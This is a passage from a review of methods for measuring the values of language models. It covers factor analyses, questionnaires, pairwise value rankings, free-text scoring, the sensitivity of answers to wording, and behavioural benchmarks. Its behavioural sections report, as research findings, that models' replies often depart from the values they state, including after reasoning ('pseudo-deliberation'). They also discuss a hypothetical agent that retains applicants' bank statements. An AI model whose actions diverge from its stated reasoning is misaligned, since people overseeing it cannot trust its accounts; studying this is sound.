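| Social Responsibility | Equity 0.890, empathy 0.885 | 43 | 0.957 |
| Risk-Taking | Challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804 | 24 | 0.919 |
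| Rule-Following | Realism 0.708, order 0.694 | 15 | 0.842 |
| Self-Competence | Confidence 0.601, impact 0.527 | 6 | 0.761 |
| Rationality | Objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649 | 4 | 0.722 |

Risk-Taking and Rule-Following correlate at −0.55, so the models' values show something like the oppositions on Schwartz's circle. Rationality has no close human counterpart and correlates at less than 0.5 with each of his ten values. Social Responsibility is a less satisfactory dimension because it contains nearly half the values and ranges from empathy to accuracy and professionalism. A kind but careless adviser and a blunt but careful one could therefore get the same score. Its high alpha is partly due to its size, since alpha tends to rise with the number of items.

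Ye and colleagues object to nearly every stage of the earlier derivation. They argue that asking a model for its values invites answers that sound good, as it does with people, and misses values that emerge only in particular situations. When they checked the earlier word list, they found nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism. They add that changing the randomness settings does little to make one model answer like several respondents with different values.

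They also argue that two words can appear in the same list even if the values they represent don't correlate. To test this, they matched the earlier words to Schwartz's values and computed correlations by the earlier method. Benevolence and achievement, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, had a correlation of 0.71, while benevolence and universalism, which are neighbours, had a correlation of −0.10. This test is weaker than it looks because it assumes that models share the human circle, which is part of what both papers set out to discover, but the complaint about direct questions doesn't depend on it.

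The newer scheme also has mixed support. Ye and colleagues tested how well it reproduced the correlations in data they had held back. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, it scored 0.68, above Schwartz's four broad groups (0.56) and his ten values (0.23) but below the minimum of 0.90 that researchers usually want. On another index, where lower is better, it did slightly worse than the four groups (0.12 against 0.10). It predicted which of two models was safer with 87 per cent accuracy (±9 points), against 81 per cent (±15 points) for the four groups, but these ranges overlap.

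The steering instructions are also a worry because they come from Schwartz's values. An instruction to seek excitement presumably raises boldness, adventure and thrill-seeking together in all 33 models, so the analysis may find a factor that the steering created. Ye and colleagues reply that favouring one value does not change how values correlate, and that their factors correlate only weakly to moderately with Schwartz's. Yet their figures include a correlation of −0.78 between Risk-Taking and security. Repeating the analysis without the steering would help, but would leave only 33 respondents for 123 values.

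### Few respondents, many relatives

Factor analysis of people normally assumes that each respondent adds independent evidence. But language models are few, learn from much the same text, and are often built from one another. Of the 33 models in the study by Ye and colleagues, five are Meta's Llama models, six are Tulu 2 and Vicuna models that developers made by training Llama 2 further, and seven are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

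A factor analysis can group two values into one dimension merely because some of the models share a developer. For example, a study might test 20 models, ten from each of two developers. If one developer trains its models to value both humour and thrift, and the other ignores both, the two values will correlate strongly across the 20 models and the analysis will group them. Among models from the same developer, the correlation might be zero. Testing ten more models from the same two developers would make the result look more reliable but add almost no evidence that humour and thrift belong to one dimension.

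Resampling doesn't make up for having too few subjects. Ye and colleagues follow a rule of at least five data points per variable, which means at least 615 for 123 values. They built the scheme from half of their 693 subjects, about 350, and filled the gap by bootstrapping, which draws repeatedly from the same subjects.

Later studies at least check for this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) repeats its five-factor analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer's models each time, to see whether the factors depend on any one developer. *CogBattery* (2026), a study of thinking tasks, analyzes 54 models individually and then as 23 family averages, and reports two dimensions both ways. This agreement supports the number of dimensions, but the main component among the individual models correlated at 0.80 with the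 logarithm of model size, so it may largely reflect scale. A value factor could likewise reflect size, or the amount of safety training a model has had.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers can get round the shortage of respondents by studying many answers from one family of models and grouping the values by meaning. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild*, a study at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had produced 91 per cent of the sampled conversations, also read them and named the values they contained.

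Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that guides how a model reasons or chooses a response. For example, when a user complains that her job doesn't suit her, the label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests learning something new from the job.

The process produced 3,307 distinct values. The researchers used embeddings to cluster them into 266 groups, then 26, then five: Practical, Epistemic, Social, Protective and Personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent of the conversations.

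Huang and colleagues found a counterpart for every value in Schwartz's scheme, as well as values that few human schemes include, such as logical coherence and strategic thinking. The lower levels of their hierarchy also separate values that share a name, such as the autonomy of a patient, a learner and a team.

Clustering by meaning cannot show whether the categories are separable, that is, whether a model can score high on one and low on another. Human reviewers accepted the value labels 98.8 per cent of the time, but agreeing with a proposed label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. Many of the most common labels, such as clarity and thoroughness, are closer to signs of good work than to priorities for choosing between conflicting goods.

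In *Divergence or Fusion?*, a workshop poster at AAAI 2026, Ma, Tong and colleagues used five categories with the same names in a ranking task. They chose five values for each category and asked 20 models, 11 Chinese and nine American, to rank all 25 without giving the models a role or a situation. A category's score is the mean rank of its five values, so lower scores mean higher priority and 13 is the midpoint. The models ranked protective and epistemic values highest and personal values, such as emotional expression, lowest. The Chinese and American models did not differ significantly on any category, though with so few models the comparison was likely to detect only a large difference.

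Practical values were among the most frequent in Claude's conversations, but protective values ranked above them on the poster. These results are compatible because the frequency of a value depends on what users ask for as well as on what the model prioritizes. Most people come to a chatbot with a task, so helpfulness comes up constantly, while a reason to prevent harm arises only occasionally.

These values can also be grouped differently. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) regroups the values from *Values in the Wild* using a method meant to predict how a model's values generalise in further training. The method was applied to one open model, Olmo-3.1-32B, and set to produce four groups. One group was about completing tasks and another about avoiding harm. Those two match earlier categories, but overall the four groups only partly resemble the original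 five.

Neither the five categories nor the five factors of Ye and colleagues include a separate dimension for the system's own continuation or resources. Users rarely make requests that affect whether a chatbot will be replaced, so a scheme derived from ordinary requests will cover social values far better than values concerning the system itself.

### Sorting 140 statements

A model may resemble people in its average scores on the same dimensions and still organise its values differently. For instance, people who rate family loyalty highly might usually rate respect for elders highly too, while in models the two could be unrelated. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared both average priorities and how values relate to each other, using a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements against each other into columns with a fixed number of places.

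The researchers wrote 140 moral statements based on Schwartz's 19 values and tagged them with moral foundations. Thirty-five people sorted the statements into nine columns, from +4 to −4. The columns have eight places at each end and 28 in the middle, so moving one statement up means moving another down. Twelve models from four families ranked all 140 statements, and a fixed rule divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model was run ten times at each of two randomness settings, giving 240 sorts.

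The factor analysis for a Q-sort correlates people instead of values, so each factor is a group of people who sorted the values similarly. Zheng and colleagues found three factors and named them Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (eight), and Liberty and Accountability (five). On average, leaving out one person barely changed the factors.

The models matched people weakly in both structure and average priorities. To compare structure, the researchers made a map of the statements for people and another for each model, rotated the maps into the best overlap and correlated them. The highest correlation was 0.37, for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Comparing the distances between statements gave no value above 0.18. For average priorities, the correlation between a model's mean sort and the closest of the three human factors had a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33.

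A serious weakness of the structural comparison is that the human map comes from differences between people, while each model's map comes from differences between its own repeated answers. Two Qwen3 models gave the same sort every time, so they had no map. At the lower randomness setting, the three models whose runs agreed least had the three highest rotation scores, which suggests that high scores partly reflect inconsistency. A single map built from all 12 models would be more comparable to the human one, but it would rest on 12 respondents from four model families.

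The statements also cover Schwartz's values unevenly. Forty-two of the 140 concern justice and the welfare of all people, and none concern stimulation, humility or control over resources. In the human reference, the composite sort for Empathic Protection oddly gives its lowest ranking to a statement that a society which tolerates widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally. Some participants may have rated the tolerance of homelessness and hunger instead of the statement condemning it. The statements were in English, and only six of the 35 participants gave English as a native language.

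Wording affected the models as well. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its average sorts for the original and paraphrased prompts was only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other. They ran each prompt only three times, but these correlations are about as low as those between the models and people. A weak match with people may therefore reflect unstable answers as much as different values.

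## Values stated in words: questionnaires, forced choices and free text

Once a tester has chosen the dimensions, the easiest way to score a model on them is to ask it. She can have the model rate statements, make it choose between two options, or let it write freely and then look for values in the text. All three methods measure the values the model states rather than those it acts on.

### Rating a portrait

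A tester gives a model one of Schwartz's portraits by describing, for example, a person who wants equal treatment for everyone in the world. The tester numbers the questionnaire's six answers and tells the model to pick one. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt. It requires a single option, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a short reason, all in a fixed sentence pattern so that a program can find the number of the chosen answer. The scoring is then the same as for people.

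A model assigns a probability to each possible reply, so it has no single answer to record. Suppose that on a six-point scale it gives a 6 with probability 0.55, a 5 with probability 0.25 and a 2 with probability 0.20. A tester who always takes the most likely reply records a 6, while one who averages many sampled replies gets about 4.95. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put questions from the World Values Survey to models in three languages and found that this choice significantly changed the results, as did letting the model reason before it answered. He recommends letting the model reason and taking dozens of samples. He also found that two common measures of the distance between models' answers and people's correlated only weakly, so a model may seem close to a population on one measure and far from it on the other.

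### Ratings and advice

Even a carefully sampled questionnaire rating may differ from what the model tells its users. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *ValueBench* and built a test based on it. They collected 44 psychological questionnaires covering 453 dimensions and had a language model rewrite the statements as requests for advice. For example, a statement about hoping that other people know of one's links to big names, from a scale for the desire to gain face, becomes a user's question about whether to hope for this. The model under test answers in free text, and GPT-4 Turbo rates the answer from 0 (a firm no) to 10 (a firm yes). A value's score is the average rating over its items, with a rating r replaced by 10 − r where the statement opposes the value.

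Ren and colleagues tested six models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Mistral series. All six scored high on security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism and much lower on power. They differed more on hedonism, decisiveness and concern with face. On the item about big names, three models rated their agreement with the original statement at 0, 6 and 0, but their advice scored 8, 1 and 9. Ren and colleagues trust the advice more because users do ask models for advice and chat models often refuse to rate themselves.

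One item is weak evidence of a general mismatch, and the two answers need not conflict. A model may answer that it does not seek status because it is a program, and still tell a job-seeker that good contacts help. The advice score measures what the model recommends to users, which is usually what a tester of social values wants to know. Rewriting the statements as questions also adds noise, as Ren and colleagues concede, because psychologists validated the original statements, not the new questions.

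A later experiment with newer models found that whole value profiles differed between a questionnaire and situations in which values conflict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a questionnaire of 40 portraits. They also asked the models about situations that set two of Schwartz's values against each other, such as a government plan to monitor all data to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o scored both sets of answers from 1 to 6 on each value, and the researchers centred the scores. Benevolence and tradition scored higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, by an average of 0.64 and 0.78 points. Conformity scored lower in nine models (average shift −0.99) and universalism in eight (−0.53).

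The researchers wrote only three scenarios for each of 12 pairs of values, so other scenarios might have produced different shifts. Still, anyone who used the questionnaire to predict how these models weigh one value against another would have been wrong on several dimensions.

### Dilemmas and the Bradley-Terry model

Forced choices make a model prioritize one value over another, whereas a questionnaire lets it give every portrait a 6. For example, a manager might ask whether to publish everyone's pay, which serves fairness, or keep it confidential, which serves privacy. The tester decides in advance which value each option serves, makes the model choose, and counts how often it chooses each value over many such dilemmas. The counts measure priority rather than adherence, since a model may choose a value often only because it gives the alternatives little weight.

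The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from pairwise contests, turns the counts into a single ranking. It assigns each value a strength s, and the chance that value A beats value B is

P(A beats B) = s<sub>A</sub> / (s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>)

If A beats B in 15 of 20 trials and B beats C in 12 of 20, the ratio of A's strength to B's is 15:5, or 3:1, and the ratio of B's to C's is 12:8, or 1.5:1. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 4.5:1 for A to C, so A should beat C in 4.5/5.5 of their trials, or about 82 per cent.

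If A beats C much less often than that, no single ranking describes the model's choices. C might even beat A, which would make the three values form a cycle. This could happen if the model's priorities depend on the subject. For example, fairness might beat privacy in questions about pay, privacy might beat loyalty in questions about medical records, and loyalty might beat fairness in questions about family.

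The tester needs many trials to detect such a failure. With 20 trials per pair, the predicted 82 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence range of roughly 54 to 95. If A won only 10 of its 20 trials against C, the evidence of a failure would be borderline, because that count is uncertain too. With 200 trials per pair and the same proportions, the range narrows to about 75 to 87 per cent, and an even split between A and C would be strong evidence against a single ranking. The trials should also use different dilemmas. If a model always answers one dilemma the same way, repeating it 20 times produces 20 wins out of 20 but little information about how the model would choose in another.

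### A ranking of 3,302 values

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, a researcher using the name Tim fitted Bradley-Terry models to a much larger set of contests. He used a public 2025 dataset of 43,960 questions, each setting two values against each other. The 3,302 values came from *Values in the Wild*, the study of Claude's conversations. In one question, meant to set legal justice against experience sharing, a volunteer on a cold case asks how to recover files from a suspect's wiped hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. An automatic grader scored the reply 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice won even though the reply hardly expressed it.

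Many of the questions nudge the model towards one of the two values, so the fitted model includes an extra term, b, for the nudge:

log-odds that A beats B = θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub> + b

Here θ is the logarithm of a value's strength. For Grok-4, θ is 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint". The gap of 7.10 implies that, without a nudge, dramatic craft wins more than 99.9 per cent of contests between them. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap is 1.73, which implies about 85 per cent.

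Tim repeatedly fitted the rankings to 90 per cent of the questions and used them to predict the winners in the rest, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 88.1 per cent for Grok-4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini. He also had an AI auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models, using 20 pairs of values on which the rankings predicted clear preferences. The conversations matched the rankings more often than chance, though less so for GPT-4.1-mini, which had smaller gaps between the paired values.

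Accuracy may be low for o4-mini because its priorities are weak or change with the situation. Tim warns that the Bradley-Terry model assumes priorities stay the same across situations. The value labels may also be too fine. With 43,960 questions for 3,302 values, each value appears in only about 27 comparisons on average, and a grader can hardly tell some of the values apart.

### Reading values out of free text

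Free text lets a tester score whatever a model writes, rather than only its choices among preset options. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies one such method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, to people's blogs and the output of 17 models. A language model first breaks the text into "perceptions", short, self-contained statements that each express a value. A second model, ValueLlama, which the researchers trained for the purpose, estimates the probability that each perception is relevant to a given value and the probabilities that it supports or opposes that value. If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the perception supports or opposes the value, its score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. The value's score is the average of these perception scores.

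The method can score any value the tester names. The table below gives an invented example for privacy, using three statements by a property-rental chatbot.

| Perception | Relevance | Support | Opposition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords should learn only what a tenancy requires. | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | +0.89 |
| Knowing an applicant's family plans helps a landlord choose. | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.50 |
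| An empty flat costs money every week. | 0.10 | – | – | not counted |

The chatbot's privacy score is (0.89 − 0.50) / 2, or about 0.2. A text of mild remarks in favour of privacy could get the same score, so a tester should look at the spread as well as the average.

On 200 test items about values, none of them in its training data, ValueLlama classified relevance correctly 90.0 per cent of the time and direction 91.5 per cent. Ye and colleagues compared their method with ordinary questionnaires and with ValueBench, using pairs of dimensions that should correlate, such as indulgence and hedonism. Across the 17 models, the average correlation for these pairs was 0.57 under the new method, 0.21 under questionnaires and −0.01 under ValueBench. Both older methods also produced almost entirely positive correlations among Schwartz's ten values, even between opposites. Some models apparently give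 high ratings to everything or answer yes to most requests for advice. Centring the scores did not restore the expected pattern.

The neater structure may come from the scorer rather than the models. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama learned in training which values belong together. If it gives a text in favour of pleasure some credit for both hedonism and indulgence, the two scores will correlate whatever the 17 models' values are. The method also agreed poorly with an established dictionary of value words. On 791 blogs written by people, the two methods' scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. The dictionary misses a lot because it counts words without regard to context, but the low correlations don't show which method is wrong.

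The method also predicted most accurately which models were safer, at 85.6 per cent (±14.1 points), against 67.8 per cent for ValueBench (±20.6) and 56.7 per cent for questionnaires (±26.0). However, it had an advantage because the texts it scored were replies to prompts from the same collection that supplied the safety scores.

Scores from any free-text method depend on the judge. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports an experiment in which several language models rated 10,000 texts for each value on a scale from −10 to 10. For the same text and value, some models gave strongly negative ratings and others positive ones, and paraphrasing the judge's instructions also changed the ratings. Scores were steadier and agreed better with human labels when the judges ranked texts against each other. A tester comparing two models' free-text scores should therefore at least use the same judge and instructions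 for both.

### Questions written to separate models

A question can't show how models differ if they all give the same answer. Almost any chatbot, for example, will agree that firefighters need working equipment. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, argue that any fixed test eventually has this problem, because general questions become too easy and published ones may have been in the models' training data. When the researchers gave a fixed test to o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were nearly identical, even across different values.

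Their platform, which covers 33 models, instead uses a program that writes new questions and updates them as new models come out. The 27 dimensions are Schwartz's ten values, the five moral foundations, the six parts of the scheme by Biedma and colleagues, and six domains of safety. The program searches for questions x that maximise

(1 − α) · D(x) + α · I(x)

where D is the divergence between the values that different models express in their answers, I measures how closely the answers are tied to values at all, and α sets the balance between the two.

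The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of divergence, ranges from 0 to 1. If two models both express the value of achievement in 90 per cent of their answers to a question, the divergence is 0. If one does so in 90 per cent and the other in 10 per cent, it is about 0.53. The second term is meant to exclude questions, such as a hard chemistry problem, on which models disagree for reasons unrelated to values.

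One of the resulting questions compares learning by experience with traditional, structured teaching. According to Yao and colleagues, o3-mini's answer favored experience and creativity, in line with its scores for self-direction and stimulation, while DeepSeek-R1's answer favored standard instruction, in line with its score for conformity. The generated questions also separated the four models that the fixed test could not. Fifteen users rated the platform as effective and informative, which is evidence that it is useful but does not show that its scores are right.

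*AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) extends the search for questions that divide models. Its program starts with general topics and picks the one that looks most likely to do so. Language models then write more specific questions about that topic, often involving a particular country or a recent event. The program keeps a question if the models' answers express different values, then repeats the process. The researchers used the resulting 12,310 questions to compare 16 models on Schwartz's ten values.

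For each question, a model states its position and gives three reasons, and GPT-4o marks which values the reasons express. A model that expresses a value is counted as beating those that don't, and a rating system designed for games turns these results into a win rate. As a check, the researchers told o3-mini to express each value in turn. Its score for the requested value rose from 76 to 99 on average, and its scores for opposing values fell from 76 to 41. The test therefore responds to changes in the values a model expresses.

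The scores compare models with each other, so they are easy to misread as a ranking of one model's values. Without special instructions, o3-mini scored 88 on achievement and 41 on security. Its output mentioned achievement more often than that of most other models, and security less often, but the scores don't show whether it puts achievement above security. Even if all 16 models put security first, their security scores could still range from low to high.

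Choosing questions because models disagree on them also exaggerates how much the models disagree. Two models that agree on 98 topics out of 100 will look like opposites if the program finds the other two topics and writes all its questions about them. Duan and colleagues accept this focus on differences because they say older tests already cover the values that models share. Their scores can help a buyer choose between models, but they are a poor guide to how differently two models will treat ordinary requests.

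### How much the wording matters

Du and colleagues tested how stable verbal answers are in four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the 40 portraits and 1,613 dilemmas, each offering two actions that serve different values. Each model answered every question ten times, then did the same for five paraphrases of each question, for versions with one to four misspelt words, and for versions with altered answer options. Separately, each model wrote freely about each original question, again ten times.

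| Model | Portraits: rating changed at least once | Dilemmas: action changed at least once | Portraits: same stance in all free texts | Dilemmas: same stance in all free texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% | 41.8% |

The models answered dilemmas more consistently than they rated portraits, partly because a dilemma has two possible answers and a portrait has six. A move from 5 to 6 on a portrait counts as a change, although it hardly affects the profile. Free-text answers were unstable in all four models, which often repeated the prompt instead of taking a position.

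Testing a model only by repeating the same prompt can make it look more reliable than it is. Mistral-7B gave the same rating every time the prompt was repeated, but kept that rating only 20.5 per cent of the time after small changes to the prompt. Llama-3-8B strongly favoured whichever option came second. It kept its original choice of action in only 36 per cent of cases when the content of the two options was swapped, but in about 87 per cent when the option labels were changed from numbers to letters. The models' confidence scores correlated only weakly with stability, so they were little help in spotting unstable answers.

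Larger and newer models appear to answer much more consistently when questions are reworded. In the closest test so far, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three frontier models clinical dilemmas and reworded the phrases that expressed the values, changing between 20 and 100 per cent of the words. On average, fewer than 9 per cent of answers departed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3 per cent when the wording stayed the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. Heavier rewording made almost no difference. However, the rest of each case and the two options stayed the same, so this was a milder test than a full paraphrase.

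These percentages look far better than those for the small models partly because the studies count differently. Du and colleagues count a question as changed if even one answer in ten differs. By that rule, a model that departs from its usual answer 9 per cent of the time on every question would have about 61 per cent of its questions counted as changed (1 − 0.91<sup>10</sup>). Even the 3 per cent rate for identical wording would give 26 per cent.

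Option order also seems to matter less in newer models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings which tested models including Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, reversed the order of the answer options and found that models' average scores changed by only 0.03. Across models, scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93 for closed answers and 0.73 for open ones, perhaps because open answers are noisier. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models' choices in scenarios were highly stable across prompts, while their self-ratings were moderately sensitive to the prompt.

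Stable answers to single items do not guarantee stable conclusions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the official wording of a 62-item political questionnaire with a paraphrase, in English and Spanish. Mistral Large's answers to the two versions correlated at 0.91 or more, but a correlation stays high even if the paraphrase shifts every answer in the same direction. For GPT-3.5, the gap between Spanish and English economic scores was +2.125 with the official wording and practically zero with the paraphrase. The researchers collected the two sets of answers separately, so wording may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who had used only the official version would have reported a difference between languages that the paraphrase did not confirm.

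### When averaging helps

The usual reply to these problems is that averaging over many prompts recovers the model's stable tendency, so no single answer matters. Johnson found that models' answers could change with the spelling of "organisation" or a capital letter in "God", so she worded each survey question in 6 to 20 ways and pooled the answers, which made the results more stable.

Simple arithmetic shows why the tester has to vary the wording and not just repeat the question. Suppose that, on a six-point scale, a change of wording typically moves a model's average answer by 0.6 points and random sampling moves a single answer by 0.5. Asking one version 100 times removes nearly all of the sampling error but leaves the 0.6 points due to that version. Asking ten versions ten times each also takes 100 queries, and it reduces the typical error to about 0.2:

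√(0.6² / 10 + 0.5² / 100) ≈ 0.2

Averaging over paraphrases works if different wordings push the answer in different directions, so that their effects cancel out. It would not help with Llama-3-8B, which tends to choose the second option however the question is worded. The tester also has to show each dilemma in both orders. If a model always picks the second option, averaging the two orders gives 50 per cent for each value, the same result as for a model that gives the two values equal weight. The tester should therefore report the results for each order before combining them.

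Paraphrases must also keep the meaning of the original question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol received only the incomplete first part of a survey question, misread it, and wrote five versions that did not fit the original answers. The researchers solved this by including the answers in the request for paraphrases and having a model check that the answers still made sense. Without such a check, a tester may average over several different questions and mistake the result for a tendency.

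Even with good paraphrases, the average can match none of the model's answers. If half the wordings get a 1 and the other half a 6, the mean of 3.5 suggests a moderate view that the model never expressed. The spread of the answers would show this.

A tester can safely average scores over changes in spelling, sentence structure and option order, since none of them should affect a value. But she should report a separate score for each role, because the effects of role are part of what she wants to know. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had their ten models argue for one side of a conflict, argue for the other, or answer without a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the role favoured it, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between when there was no role. An average over these roles would depend mainly on how many of each the tester had included. The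 letting chatbot should therefore get one privacy score for its answers to tenants and another for its answers to landlords.

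## Values shown in action

Acts can be better evidence of a value than statements because they usually require the agent to give something up, which shows what it ranks lower. For example, a chatbot that lets flats can praise privacy without giving anything up, but when it leaves an applicant's e-mails unread, it loses a quick way to fill a flat.

An act is still ambiguous because several causes can produce it. Suppose the agency asks an agent to close the files of rejected applicants, and the agent leaves their bank statements on the server. The table lists four possible causes and a change that would test each.

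| Cause | Explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The agent ranks the agency's convenience above the applicants' privacy | Make the old statements useless to the agency |
| Instruction | The agency's instructions forbid deleting financial records | Remove the instruction |
| Habit | Training taught the agent never to delete files, whatever they contain | Give it duplicate copies of a brochure to clear out |
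| Lack of skill | The agent never found the tool for deleting files | Ask it outright to delete one file |

The tester has good evidence of a value if she has ruled out the other three causes and the agent deletes the statements once keeping them no longer helps the agency.

### What people and models choose

*Knowing But Not Doing* introduced VALACT-15K, a dataset that lets researchers compare questionnaire answers with choices in realistic dilemmas. It draws on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, 600 each about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For every request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one possible action for each of Schwartz's ten values. These 20 actions form five questions with four options each, which makes 15,000 questions in total.

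In one question, a separated mother learns that her ex-partner will take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such a step first. One option is to insist on being consulted about all future plans, which presumably represents the value of power. Another is to remind him of the family's traditions. Two experts reviewed a sample of 50 questions and picked the action that matched a given value 91.3 per cent of the time.

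Ten models answered the questions and filled in the questionnaire of 40 portraits. So did 55 people born in the United States, each of whom saw a little over 100 of the dilemmas. The researchers kept the 47 people who passed enough attention checks. They then computed two average profiles for each group, one from its centred questionnaire ratings and one from how often it chose each value's action. The two profiles correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

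The researchers call this a "knowledge-action gap", but the study gives no reason to think that models are less consistent than people. It compares only ten values, so a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

The average profiles of the 47 people and ten models also correlated at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the dilemmas, so both groups shifted in much the same way from one test to the other. A simpler explanation than hypocrisy is that the two tests measure different things. On the questionnaire, respondents judge how much the aim in a portrait resembles their own in general, whereas a dilemma makes only some values relevant. For example, someone who loves excitement has little reason to choose the exciting option in a dispute about a toddler. Some of the generated actions may also be plainly bad advice, which both groups would avoid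 whatever their values.

Not knowing which action reflects a value explains little of the gap. When told to pick the action that best reflected a named value, four of the models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy fell when they had to answer as a person who strongly holds the value, most of all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dropped 3.9 points on average and 6.6 points for achievement. The researchers interpret this as resistance to role-play, but it could also reflect realistic role-play, since a person who prizes achievement would not choose the action that reflects it every time.

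A second finding is that models agree with each other far more than people do, though some of the variation among people is noise that would shrink if they answered more questions. On the dilemmas, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The human data are noisier because each value came up only about 43 times per person, compared with about 30,000 times for most of the models, and because people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4 per cent of the time.

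### Whether reasoning closes the gap

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tests whether models follow their stated values more closely when they think before answering. For its framework, VALDI, GPT-4o rewrote 1,194 dilemmas from existing collections as 4,941 requests for advice, none of which names a value.

For each request, a model stated whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values (+1, −1 or 0). It also wrote two replies to the user, one directly and one after setting out four steps of reasoning. Two other OpenAI models then labelled the values in each reply. Because the stated values and the replies concern the same dilemma, this design avoids the mismatch between general portraits and particular situations.

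Rakshit and colleagues ran all four models on the same 500 scenarios. They scored how well the stated labels matched the labels on the reply, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | −0.038 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | +0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | −0.045 |
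| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | −0.043 |

Reasoning widened the gap for three of the four models and did not close it for the fourth. GPT-4o's result was similar on the full set of 4,941 scenarios, where its score fell from 0.451 to 0.422.

The changes are small, however. A second measure adds up the differences between the stated and expressed labels for all ten values and divides by 20, the largest possible total. For GPT-4o it rose from 0.1685 to 0.1785, which amounts to one label moving by one step in every five scenarios.

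Rakshit and colleagues call the pattern "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but does not lead to matching behaviour. Their scoring may overstate the gap because it treats a value missing from the reply as neutral. If a model states that its advice should encourage seven values, then writes a short reply about the two that matter most, it gets five mismatches even though it contradicted nothing it stated.

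The same doubt applies to Rakshit and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o often brought up power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply, while it kept security and universalism more often. They suggest that later training favours socially acceptable answers. But people also consider points and then drop them when they deliberate, so an omission may be a sign that the reasoning worked. A stricter test would count only replies that discourage a value the model had stated it should encourage.

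The researchers also tried to fix the mismatch. When a group of models checked GPT-4o's direct reply against its stated values and rewrote it, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.577 after two rounds. Correcting the reasoning before the reply had almost no effect (0.432 to 0.444). The same labelling method guided the rewriting and scored the result, which favours the rewritten replies. But in a blind comparison, human judges who expressed a preference chose the rewritten reply about two thirds of the time.

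### Tasks with two defensible outcomes

When a model chooses an option or writes advice, it only produces text. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents operate software. Its 394 environments cover 16 domains, and each is a small program with records and tools for reading, adding, changing or deleting them. Agents carry out 4,335 tasks in these environments, and each task puts two values in conflict.

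The values come from 28 schemes with 332 dimensions in total, the widest coverage of any test so far. However, many of the dimensions are not values in the sense of priorities between goods. Anxiety, belief in fate and analytic thinking, for example, come from personality inventories and measures of thinking style. Schwartz's values and the moral foundations fit the definition much better.

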